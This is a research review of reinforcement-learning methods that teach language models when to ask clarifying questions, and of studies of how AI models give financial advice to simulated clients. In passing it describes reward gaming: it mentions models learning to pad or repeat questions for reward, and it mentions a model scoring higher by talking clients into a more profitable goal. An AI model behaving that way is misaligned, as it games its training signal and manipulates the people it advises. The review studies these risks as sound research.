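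The labels depend on which goals the developer simulates. If 19 of 20 simulated clients were saving for a house, immediately recommending cash would score 9.5 on average, and asking about the goal first would add only half a point. A developer who simulates too narrow a range of clients will therefore train a model that asks too little.

*STaR-GATE* (2024), by Andukuri and colleagues, is one of two other early designs that also look ahead. It uses an oracle model to write a good final response. The model being trained practises asking questions, and the method fine-tunes it on the conversations that make the oracle's response most likely. But the method judges each conversation as a whole. If the model asks where the money came from, then asks about the goal and gives good advice, it learns to repeat both questions, even if only the second one helped.

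*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, simulates the conversation that would follow a reply. Its reward combines task success, efficiency and how engaging the user would find the conversation. Asking a question raises the reward if the improvement in the result outweighs the loss of efficiency. Rewarding engagement seems risky for financial advice, because clients can enjoy talking to an adviser whose recommendations don't suit them.

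### Rewarding what the client's answer adds

Most of the newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many conversations and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), starts several conversations from the same request and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If four conversations score 10, 7, 7 and 4, training encourages what the model did in the first and discourages what it did in the last. If the model doesn't ask a question in any of them, it can't learn from the group that asking would have helped.

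In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present CIGAsk, which rewards each question separately. The information reward for a question is

ln P(right answer, given the conversation with the user's reply) − ln P(right answer, given the same conversation without that reply)

The method is called counterfactual information gain because it compares the probability of the right answer with and without the client's reply. A frozen copy of the starting model computes both probabilities. Suppose the client is saving for a house, so the right answer is cash. If the frozen model gives cash a probability of 0.2 without her reply and 0.8 with it, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A reply about where the money came from would leave the probability at 0.2, so the reward would be zero.

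The method multiplies this reward by 0.3 and adds the result to a score for the final answer. It also adds 0.3 if the model asks when the request is ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 if the model doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus. The training data must therefore include the right answer to each request and a label for whether the request is ambiguous.

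The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about tables and text in companies' financial reports. One question asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for two years. GPT-4o played a user who knew which year was meant. A model that was only prompted to ask clarifying questions asked for "more context", got the same question back and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

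The researchers also removed parts of the reward to see what each part did. The answer score below measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, with a maximum of 1.

| Reward | Answer score | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when the request was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Final answer and information | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
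| Final answer and bonus for asking at the right time | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Most of the increase in asking came from the bonus. The information reward made the questions more useful, but adding it to the bonus also raised needless asking from 17 to 26 percent. Only 16 percent of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, about six in ten of the conversations in which the full version asked a question didn't need one. The penalty applies once per conversation, so further needless questions don't increase it.

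The method would be harder to use for advice, because the frozen model can score a question only when the right answer is known. A company's operating loss for 2019 is in the table, but someone would have to decide the right advice for each simulated client.

### Rewarding a good question

A developer who has no right answers to grade against can reward the question itself. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade each question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and whether it narrowed the uncertainty to something specific. The model being trained also earned a point for putting its private reasoning in one marked block and its question in another. It got no reward for completing the user's task.

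The training data were 25,000 deliberately ambiguous synthetic conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants. Training raised the share of successful bookings from 25.6 to 46.2 percent and cut the average conversation from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4 reached 44.1 percent.

Ordinary preference training did almost as well, scoring 45.7 percent against 46.2. Its training pairs contrasted successful conversations that included a question with failed ones that left it out. The difference in scores is well within the variation between runs, so most of the benefit may come from training data that show what happens when the model doesn't ask, rather than from the choice of algorithm. The tests also drew on the same collection of bookings as the training data, which may have raised the scores of all the trained versions.

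*SpeakRL* acknowledges that its reward doesn't penalise needless questions and that a model could learn to ask long or repetitive ones to earn more reward. That may do little harm in bookings designed to be ambiguous, but it could reasonably annoy a client who has already given her goal and her date.

In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise a model for asking bad questions. The model interviews a user before a research agent spends perhaps half an hour writing a report. The researchers made a hidden list of what the user wants from requirements they had removed from detailed research requests and from the criteria that graders use to judge the reports. They built 371 sequences of questions from 50 requests, with later questions depending on earlier answers.

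The model trains first on written conversations based on these sequences, and a second version also trains on conversations with a user simulator. The reward for an acceptable question is

2 × (similarity to the closest relevant item on the hidden list) + format score

The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. A perfect question therefore earns 3 points. The first time the model repeats itself, it gets −3 even if it asks only one question, and the second time it gets −7. It also gets penalties for irrelevant questions.

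Over nine turns, 36 percent of the *IntentRL* model's questions matched something on the hidden list, and they uncovered 27 percent of the list. CollabLLM's questions matched 18 percent of the time and uncovered 13 percent. Without the penalties, only 13 percent of the *IntentRL* model's questions matched, and they uncovered 16 percent of the list. Its score on the written conversations stayed the same, so removing the penalties lowered its results only when it had to respond to a user.

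With three turns instead of nine, 43 percent of the questions matched, but the questions uncovered only 14 percent of the list. Twelve turns uncovered slightly more than nine turns did, but the reports got worse. The developer sets the number of turns in advance, so the model learns which questions to ask but not when to stop. Nine questions might be reasonable before a half-hour research job or a full financial plan, but not before advice on where to keep $500.

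### Limiting the number of questions

M R and colleagues make questions valuable by making them scarce. They start with a detailed description of a picture, split it into separate details and hide up to 15 of them. The model sees a short request containing the rest. It asks a simulated user about the picture and then writes a full description for an image generator. Its reward is

number of hidden details in the final description / number of hidden details

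The model could guess some of these details without asking. But every conversation in a GRPO group starts from the same request, so guessing alone earns about the same expected reward in each. When a conversation scores above the group's average, it is usually because the model asked better questions.

During training, the model gets one question for each hidden detail. One version trains with a patient user who answers them all. The other trains with an impatient user who stops after p questions out of a budget of B, where

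P(p ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

With a budget of ten questions, about 35 percent of these users would stop after five or fewer. The model doesn't know the limit, so it should learn to ask the most useful questions first.

With a patient user, training raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 28 to 78 percent. When neither model could ask questions, the untrained one recovered 15 percent and the trained one 14 percent, so almost all the improvement came from asking. Training on impatient users didn't help, since the resulting model recovered 66 percent when tested with an impatient user, while the one trained on patient users recovered 69 percent. Both trained models also tended to stop asking questions too early when they could choose when to stop.

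The researchers then had 76 people test the version trained on patient users. Each person tried to recreate six pictures by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and got closer matches. Their sessions were also shorter (440 seconds against 534). But the trained model's questions were each about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers, so the drop in questions overstates how much effort they saved.

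This reward treats every missing detail as equally useful. When the researchers weighted the details by importance instead, the results hardly changed. For financial advice, though, the weights could matter a great deal. A model could recover ten facts about how a client saved her money but not when she needs it. It would be better to reward the quality of the final recommendation, so that a detail counts only if it changes the advice.

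The simplest way to discourage needless questions is to deduct points for each question asked. In their shopping test, Khebour and Krishnaswamy give 1 point for identifying the right item, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each question. A right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, so a question raises the expected score if it increases the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points.

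In the BACE method, a language model writes both a question and an answer at each turn, and a small trained component predicts which will get the higher reward. The language model first learned by imitating a program that had access to the right item and asked the best questions. Further training with GRPO made it worse, and in one of five runs it mostly stopped asking second questions. In conversations that needed two questions, BACE asked exactly two and chose the right item 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GRPO. But imitation alone reached 86 percent, and BACE's average reward over the whole test was barely higher than imitation's (0.940 against 0.938).

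In more than 99 percent of its decisions, BACE followed the rule of asking as long as more than one item was possible. The rule suits a game in which each item is a different answer, but an adviser who followed it would keep asking questions even when all the client's possible goals called for the same investment.

| Method | What earns a reward | What limits questions | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
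| CIGAsk | Right answers, informative replies, asking at the right time | Penalty for asking about a clear request, at most three questions | Questions about company reports, text passages and general knowledge |
| SpeakRL | Well-formed, relevant questions | No penalty for needless ones | Bookings |
| IntentRL | Questions close to a hidden requirement | Penalties for repetition and irrelevance, fixed number of turns | Preparing research reports |
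| M R and colleagues | Recovering hidden details | Fixed budget or the user's patience | Describing pictures |
| BACE | Choosing the right item | 0.1 points per question, at most three | Shopping |

None of these experiments trained a model to advise people about their money. CIGAsk's main test uses the vocabulary closest to financial advice, but it involves looking up numbers in a company's accounts, which requires no knowledge of the user's plans. *GUIDE*, the system that interviewed simulated investors, gave investment advice, but it chose its questions with a formula rather than learning from experience which ones help.

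### Simulated users who know what they want

All five methods in the table rely on a simulated or scripted user with a fixed goal. *IntentRL* keeps the user's wishes the same throughout the conversation, and CIGAsk's simulator has access to exactly what the user meant. In the shopping test, a script always gives the correct value. Herlihy and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that users are willing to answer and do so truthfully. Even the real people in the picture study could look at their target whenever they liked.

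The assumption is practical because it lets a developer calculate a reward by comparing the result with the goal written into the simulator's instructions. Simulators are also cheap enough to run for the thousands of conversations that reinforcement learning needs. But financial clients often don't have an explicit goal to compare a result with.

Suppose a model has learned from truthful simulated clients to ask the house-or-retirement question and act on the answer. If each question lowers the score by 0.6 points, as in the earlier interview example, the model scores 9.4 with the simulator. The table shows how it would score with clients whose answers are less reliable.

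| How often the client's answer is right | Ask once and trust the answer | Recommend the balanced fund without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.4 | 7 |
| 80% | 7.4 | 7 |
| 60% | 5.4 | 7 |

Learning to ask has made the advice worse for the least reliable clients. The developer wouldn't discover this by running more tests with the same simulator, because they would still give 9.4.

If the 80 percent client first says "retirement", it is better to ask her again in different words, as in the earlier interview. The average score is then 7.6 after the deduction for asking questions. A truthful simulator never rewards this check, because the second answer always repeats the first. *IntentRL* would discourage it, because its simulator flags a question as redundant if it is too similar to an earlier one. A model that checks an important answer may therefore lose more points than a perfect question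 would earn.

Undecided clients create a different problem. A model trained only with users who have an answer has had no reason to learn how to respond when a client says "I'm not sure" or "What do most people do?" It might press her to pick, or treat her first guess as settled. Keeping the money in cash for a year may be good advice for a client who can't yet choose between a house and retirement. But if the simulated client's instructions list retirement as her goal, cash scores 0 in the payoff table, so training would teach the model not to recommend waiting.

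The question can also influence the answer. An undecided client may go along with "You'll want this for retirement, won't you?" The same question does no harm with a simulated client whose goal is fixed, because one saving for a house will say no. Letting the goal change during the conversation would be more realistic. But if the developer scores the advice against the client's final goal, a model that scores 10 on retirement advice and 8 on house advice would score higher by talking clients into retirement. A fixed goal at least avoids rewarding this.

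Simulators may also undervalue open questions. M R and colleagues instruct their simulator to answer only what the model asks, aiming for about one detail per question. This stops the model from earning a high reward by saying "Tell me everything". But a real client asked "What would you like this money to do for you?" may mention a house, a sick parent and a plan to change jobs. A model trained with the strict simulator could learn to skip the question most likely to reveal an unexpected goal.

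### Building a more realistic client

A better simulator would keep the client's goal separate from what she says about it. Her answers could be mistaken, incomplete or affected by the wording of the question, but the developer would score advice against the goal itself. The model could then learn when to check an answer, and it would lose points for a leading question that drew out a wrong answer.

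Research on real people could supply some of the numbers needed to build a simulated client. Bond and colleagues, for example, measured how many objectives students left out and how many they added after different prompts. Training would reward a model for finding the better prompt if the simulated client omitted and added goals at the same rates, but not if it recalled everything from the start. The students were choosing schools and internships, so a developer would need to collect similar figures for financial goals.

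Some simulated clients should have no settled goal. The developer could give such a client several possible futures and score the advice across all of them, so that the score rewards keeping her options open. Training should also include clients who know what they want. If every simulated client were unreliable, the model would learn to question people who had already given a clear answer.

The way simulated users model patience also needs improvement. M R and colleagues' simulated users stopped at random points, however good the questions were. The real participants answered fewer questions with the better model, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough. The researchers suggest making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information is still missing. A simulated client who has said she needs the deposit in two years might then leave if the model asked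 about her favourite industries, but stay if it asked what she would do if prices fell.

A language model told to "act like an uncertain investor" won't necessarily show uncertainty the way real clients do. Before training, a developer could put the same questions to this simulated client and to a few hundred real ones, repeat some of the questions in different words, and compare how often the simulated and real clients change their answers, leave out a goal or say they don't know.

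## What do current models do with clients' answers, and does a follow-up question help?

A model can use a client's goal only if the client mentions it. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected 952 American adults' own written requests for advice. Each person described their finances for an AI tool that knew nothing about them and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The sample broadly matched the population by age, gender and income.

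The descriptions averaged 43 words and the two requests 27 words each. About two-thirds of the descriptions included a number, and a third included a dollar amount. The researchers used keyword searches to identify topics in people's writing and in the replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Topic | People who mentioned it | Replies that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | 59% | 96% |
| Types of investment | 58% | 95% |
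| Income | 47% | 79% |
| Attitude to risk | 43% | 66% |
| Retirement | 40% | 70% |
| Savings | 20% | 76% |
| Access to cash | 6% | 83% |

The last row counts phrases such as "emergency fund" and "cash reserve". The model usually raised this subject itself, which is useful because an emergency fund helps with most goals. At most one person in five used general words about goals and timing, such as "goal", "horizon" and "timeline", which were less common than words about savings. Words about risk were at least twice as common. The survey probably encouraged these by asking about "safer options", since "safer" counted as a risk word. Keywords also miss some goals. For example, someone who wrote "I need this in March" would not count as having mentioned timing.

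In one example from the July revision, by Choukhmane and colleagues, a 25-year-old with about $80,000 saved wanted to go out more without sacrificing the savings, and asked where to put money as interest rates fell. The request didn't say what the savings were for or when they would be needed. The model suggested index funds for money to leave alone for five years or more, and savings accounts and government bonds for goals one to five years away. This advice works if readers know when they will need the money. But the researchers needed exact amounts for their simulation, so a second model turned the advice into a single plan that put more than twice as much into share funds as into safe assets, regardless of when the person would need the money.

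### Following the advice for a lifetime

The simulation followed 1,000 imaginary people from age 22 to 89. Each year, a program picked a request from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the imaginary person's own, and sent it to GPT-5.2. The imaginary person followed the advice, and the program then drew that year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random.

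Following the advice would change most people's finances considerably. A third of respondents held no stocks, but almost everyone in the simulation held some. More than a fifth of respondents at every age had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while virtually everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30. The average allocation to stocks in the simulation was about 65 percent and declined after age 45. These patterns broadly match life cycle theory, which economists use to work out how a person should spread spending and investment risk over a lifetime.

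The advice also made people save too much by the theory's standards. More than 85 percent of the retirement withdrawals it recommended followed a popular rule of taking out no more than 4 percent a year. When people lost their jobs, their spending fell by about half, even if they had savings. To reproduce the advice, the theory would have to assume that a person values spending next year about 4 percent more than spending today.

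The researchers then replaced people's requests with a detailed one of their own. It gave the person's complete finances, set out assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and told the model to act as a trained adviser. Only about 9 percent of withdrawals now stayed within the 4 percent limit, and spending fell less after a job loss. The request also included the sentence "I do not care about wealth after death," a goal that gives a retired person a reason to spend more. Hardly any survey respondents had mentioned leaving an inheritance. Because the request changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from stating the goal.

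People's own requests also led to different advice for different groups. Requests by people who had never used AI for financial advice led to 5.7 percent less wealth at age 60 than requests by people who had, mainly because the model told them to save less. The model also advised women to hold a share of risky assets 3.5 percentage points lower than it advised for men. The researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman." About two-thirds of the gap in these requests came from what men and women had written, and a third came from the label. Choukhmane and colleagues note that the model may be making a reasonable guess about risk tolerance or repeating a bias in its training data. In either case, asking the client would provide better evidence than her gender does.

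The simulation is a good test of whether the advice is sensible on average, and the July revision found similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. But it doesn't test well whether advice serves a particular goal, because the simulated people in the life cycle model all want steady spending until they die, and none is saving for a house. The program also picked a new request every year, so the same person could ask about saving for a house at 30 and retiring early at 31.

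### One answer outweighs the rest

Relevant details that clients supply may also have little effect on the recommendation. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients and varied their age, income, savings, investment timeline, risk tolerance and other details almost independently of one another. They had four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano) build a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products.

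The researchers then fitted simple statistical models to predict each allocation from the client's details. If the predictions are accurate, the weight on each detail shows how much it influences the advice. For most of the language models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the weight. Age and timeline had much less influence, and income had very little. For GPT-5.4, the weights were more even.

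To measure how much the advice depends on a few details, Ross and Lo square each detail's share of the weight and add the squares. The score is 1 if one detail has all the weight and 0.1 if ten details share it equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its allocations to stocks, and the statistical model explained 88 percent of the variation in those allocations.

Suppose the client with $60,000 says she needs the money in two years and also describes herself as an aggressive investor. A model that mostly follows her risk tolerance could still put much of the deposit in shares. Finding out the date helps her only if the model gives it enough weight.

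Nobody knows what the correct weights are. Ross and Lo accept this and argue only that no single detail should largely determine a portfolio. In Merton's rule, which an economist might cite in reply, the client's risk aversion matters a great deal and her timeline not at all. But the rule uses her true risk aversion, which one answer measures badly, and it ignores fixed commitments such as a house deposit. The weights also depend on which clients the researchers invent. An adviser has less reason to distinguish between 20 and 30 years than between 2 and 12, so timeline would seem less important in a sample of mostly long-term investors.

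Ross and Lo repeated the test with models that had to search the web before answering. GPT-4o's concentration score fell by 65 percent for cash and 45 percent for tax-advantaged accounts, but rose by 16 percent for shares. The GPT-5.4 models' scores changed less. Searching led all four models to spread each client's money more widely, but it made the three GPT-5.4 models give different clients more similar portfolios. The average overlap between GPT-5.4 Nano's client portfolios rose from 0.33 to 0.42, where 1 means the portfolios are identical.

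Nano's explanations seemed more personal after a search, even though its portfolios became less so. When models from two other companies compared its explanations for 100 clients, they found the version written after a search more relevant to the client's profile 87 percent of the time. A developer who trained on ratings of the explanations would reward this change.

### The same client with a different answer

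Relying on one answer is riskier when the answer is noisy, and 41 percent of American households changed their answer to a question about risk between 2007 and 2009. Bakshi and colleagues measured how such changes affect advice. They gave seven current models two versions of the profile of each of 800 of these households. Both versions had the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets from 2007, but one included its 2007 answer to the risk question and the other its 2009 answer. The model replied with the percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

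The table shows how far the recommendation moved, in percentage points. The first column of figures includes households that gave the same answer both times.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
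| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For someone with $60,000, a change of 30 points moves $18,000 into or out of shares. Random variation in the models' replies explains little of this, since repeating an identical prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Rewording the prompt or telling the model that it had to act in the client's best interest made little difference. The advice still moved by 11 to 18 points with ratings that people gave six months apart, with no financial crisis in between.

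The researchers also tried every answer from 0 to 10 for each of 100 other households. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100, whatever their age or wealth.

Younger clients got the least stable advice. Averaged over all seven models, the recommendation moved by 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models reacted more strongly when they did. An older client's answer had less room to affect the advice because, even at the highest risk rating, the models limited stocks to about 55 percent for people aged 60 or over, compared with 85 percent for those under 40. Poorer households also got less stable advice, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for age and other facts.

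Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that the models give worse advice than people do. They cite a study by Rumpf and co-authors in which one model responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers did. But human advisers sometimes give similar portfolios to very different clients, so their weaker response isn't necessarily better.

### How far the advice should move

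A client's answer contains some information, so advice should change somewhat when the answer changes. By the earlier formula for noisy answers, a one-level change in the answer should move the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by about a third of a level. To convert that into a change in stocks, the researchers need to know how far a model would move its advice if the client's true attitude changed by a full level.

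They estimated this by adding a line to the prompt, which told the model that answers to the question were very reliable. They then compared the model's ordinary behaviour with a third of that response:

excess = movement per level without the line / (0.33 × movement per level with the line)

Five of the models moved their advice almost as far without the line as with it, so their excess is about 1/0.33, or 3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved its advice 77 percent as far, which gives 0.77/0.33, or about 2.3. The researchers' full calculation gives an excess of between 2.4 and 3.3 for the seven models.

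The calculation's main assumption is that a model treats the client's answer as their true attitude when the prompt calls the answer very reliable. If the model ignores that statement and keeps discounting the answer, the calculation overstates the excess. If the statement makes the model follow the answer more closely than it otherwise would, the calculation understates the excess. Bakshi and colleagues can't check which of these is true.

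The result also depends on how reliable the answer is. At the six-month retest's reliability of 0.57, the excess is between 1.8 and 2.4. At 0.8, which is higher than in any single-question retest the researchers know of, the excess is 1.3 to 1.5 for six models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 it is 1.08, and the difference from 1 could be chance. The evidence that models overreact is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the overreaction is uncertain. The benchmark also relies on each model's own view of how attitude should affect a portfolio, which could be wrong.

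### Telling the model that answers are noisy

A developer could warn the model. The researchers added a line saying that answers to the risk question were not very reliable, and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement two years later. In a test on 200 of the households, the warning reduced the average movement by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

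However, the warning also raised the average share that the models recommended holding in stocks for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, from 4 percent to 22 percent. For clients who had chosen either of the two riskiest answers, it lowered the recommended share by only 6 to 8 percentage points.

A rough calculation shows how this differs from a proper discount. Suppose a client gives the most cautious answer, 1, and her other details predict 1.7. The formula puts her attitude at 1.7 + 0.33 × (1 − 1.7), or about 1.5. If the model moves its advice by 25 points per level, which is near the middle of the range for the seven models, she should hold about 12 points more in stocks than if her answer were taken at face value. If a bold client gives the riskiest answer, 4, and his details predict 2.5, the formula puts his attitude at 3, so he should hold 25 points less. The warning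 moved the advice too far for cautious clients and not nearly far enough for bold ones.

Bakshi and colleagues explain that the models moved everyone towards a generic middle portfolio instead of the one each client's details predicted, and gave more weight to age. If the middle portfolio has 55 percent in stocks, moving a client a third of the way towards it would add 17 points for someone at 4 percent but subtract only about 8 for someone at 80 percent. Since many clients are cautious, the average recommended share of stocks rose.

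Even a proper discount would have raised the cautious client's share in stocks, which could be a mistake if her caution is real. The profile didn't include what the money was for, so if the client with $60,000 refuses all risk because she is about to buy a house, her answer is the models' only evidence of that goal. By the rough calculation above, a proper discount would raise her share in stocks from 4 to about 16 percent, or $9,600 of her house deposit. The 22 percent that the models recommended after the warning would be $13,200.

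The researchers also gave the models more answers, this time from people in the six-month retest, about how likely they would be to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. For six models, the advice moved 1.5 to 5.4 points less when the risk rating changed, but the differences between clients shrank by about as much, and average stock holdings fell by 6 to 12 points. So for most models, the extra questions made the advice more cautious without clearly making it more stable relative to how much clients differ. The extra questions were about particular products, so several good questions about the same attitude might still help.

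### Asking about the change

A warning applies to every client, including those who have really changed their minds. A follow-up question can separate those clients from the ones who made a mistake. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with the same 200 households and wrote three scripts for each. All three scripts showed the household's 2007 answer as its previous answer.

| Case | Today's answer | Client's reply to the question |
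|---|---|---|
| A | Same as before | Nothing has changed |
| B | One level higher or lower | I misunderstood, and my previous answer still holds |
| C | Same as in B | I've thought again, and the change is deliberate |

The adviser's question was always the same: which statement best described the client's current willingness to take risk, and was any difference from the previous answer a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty? Cases B and C are identical until the client replies, so a model that gives advice immediately can't tell them apart.

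A good adviser should give clients in A and B the same advice, so the researchers counted any difference as unwanted movement. They also measured how far the advice moved from A to C in the direction of the confirmed change. The table gives both figures in percentage points, averaged over the seven models.

| What the model received | Unwanted movement | Response to a confirmed change |
|---|---|---|
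| Both answers, with no question | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Both answers and the warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The question and reply as a conversation | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| The question and reply in a single prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

Without the follow-up question, the models followed today's answer even though the earlier one was also in the prompt. Storing a client's old answers may therefore do little to stabilize a model's advice unless the developer tells the model how to use them. The warning halved the unwanted movement, but it also halved the response to clients who had changed their minds. The question removed nearly all of the unwanted movement and kept the whole response to those clients. The remaining movement of 1.9 points is about the same as when the researchers repeated an identical prompt, which moved the advice by 1.1 to 4.3 points, depending on the model.

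It also cut the unwanted movement among the most cautious clients, the 58 who had previously refused all risk, from 40.2 points to 0.8.

Before collecting any answers, the researchers set three tests for each model. The conversation had to reduce the unwanted movement, keep at least 80 percent of the response to a confirmed change, and move the advice in case A by less than 3 points. Every model passed the first two tests and six passed the third. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed the third because it recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to clients for whom nothing had changed, and the margin of error extended past the limit. Its response to a confirmed change also increased the most, from 22.9 to 32.4 points. It seems to have partly discounted the new answer until the client confirmed it.

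The single prompt did almost as well as the conversation, so the benefit came from the information in the client's reply. A firm could get the same benefit from a form that displays a question asking why when a client's answer changes, and sends the explanation to the model.

### If the client's explanation is wrong

The scripts made the task easy because the client's reply named the statement that applied, so the model only had to follow it. Real clients may say something vaguer, such as "I suppose I feel a bit different now", or give a wrong explanation.

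The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose clients explain the change correctly 80 percent of the time, and the models believe whatever they say. A client who made a mistake would then get the right correction four times in five, and otherwise the full change:

unwanted movement = 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 36.8 = 8.9 points

The response to a real change would be about 0.8 × 36.8, or 29 points. Both figures are still much better than the 17.8 and 17.5 points with the warning. If the explanations were no better than a coin toss, the unwanted movement would be about 19 points and the response about 18, roughly the same as with the warning. So the follow-up question seems worth asking even if clients are fairly unreliable, as long as it doesn't annoy them.

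The estimate leaves out clients who don't know why their answer changed. The follow-up question offered uncertainty as an explanation, but none of the three scripts used it, so we don't know what the models would recommend to a client who replied "I'm not sure". They might just follow her latest answer.

The researchers also supplied the follow-up question. In the main audit, the model had to reply with only a number, so it could not ask one. The results show that current models can use a clear explanation, but not that they would notice a discrepancy and ask about it themselves.

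The question was also about risk rather than the purpose of the money. Suppose the client with $60,000 becomes more cautious because she has started looking at houses. She would truthfully confirm that the change was deliberate, and the model would reduce the stocks in all her savings, including her pension. If the model instead asked "What has changed?", she would mention the house, and the model could move only the deposit money out of stocks.

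### Tests over months and years

A single recommendation doesn't show how advice affects what a client does later. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated investors who make daily decisions about Chinese investment funds, using real market data from February 2021 to January 2026. The adviser can see each investor's profile, portfolio and earlier conversation, but not their internal state, which includes beliefs, trust, mood and perceived risk.

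Each simulated investor consists of four language-model agents. One focuses on avoiding losses, one looks for gains, one follows other people, and the fourth weighs their views and decides. When the agents disagree strongly, the investor becomes more likely to wait or consult the adviser. The adviser can make a recommendation, explain a risk, ask for clarification or suggest putting off the decision. The researchers run the same investor through the same market with and without the adviser and compare the results.

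This design can detect effects that a rating of one reply would miss. For example, reassuring advice might stop an investor from selling in a panic, or persuade her to keep an unsuitable fund. Gong and colleagues report that accurate and personalised replies did not necessarily lead to proportionally better long-term results for investors.

The simulator's hidden state is less well tested than its visible behaviour. The researchers adjusted the simulator to match how 7,199 real users spread their risk and how they bought and sold as markets moved. Many different motives could produce the same trades, so this match doesn't show that the simulated investors have realistic reasons for them. The adviser's total score combines investment results, business value and the quality of its messages, so an adviser could score well by raising returns for an investor who then couldn't pay a house deposit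 on time.

*Fund2Persona*, by contrast, gives its judge the simulated investor's objective, but the judge compares conversations rather than years of decisions. A developer could combine the two approaches by simulating an investor who plans to buy a house on a fixed date, hiding the date from the adviser, and checking whether the investor has the deposit by then.

None of these studies followed real clients who acted on a model's advice. Bakshi and colleagues observed recommendations but not their consequences, and Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether people would follow the advice. A firm with returning clients could test whether a follow-up question helps by randomly choosing who gets one when an answer changes. A few months later, it could ask both groups what the money is for, when they need it, and whether their portfolio still suits that plan.
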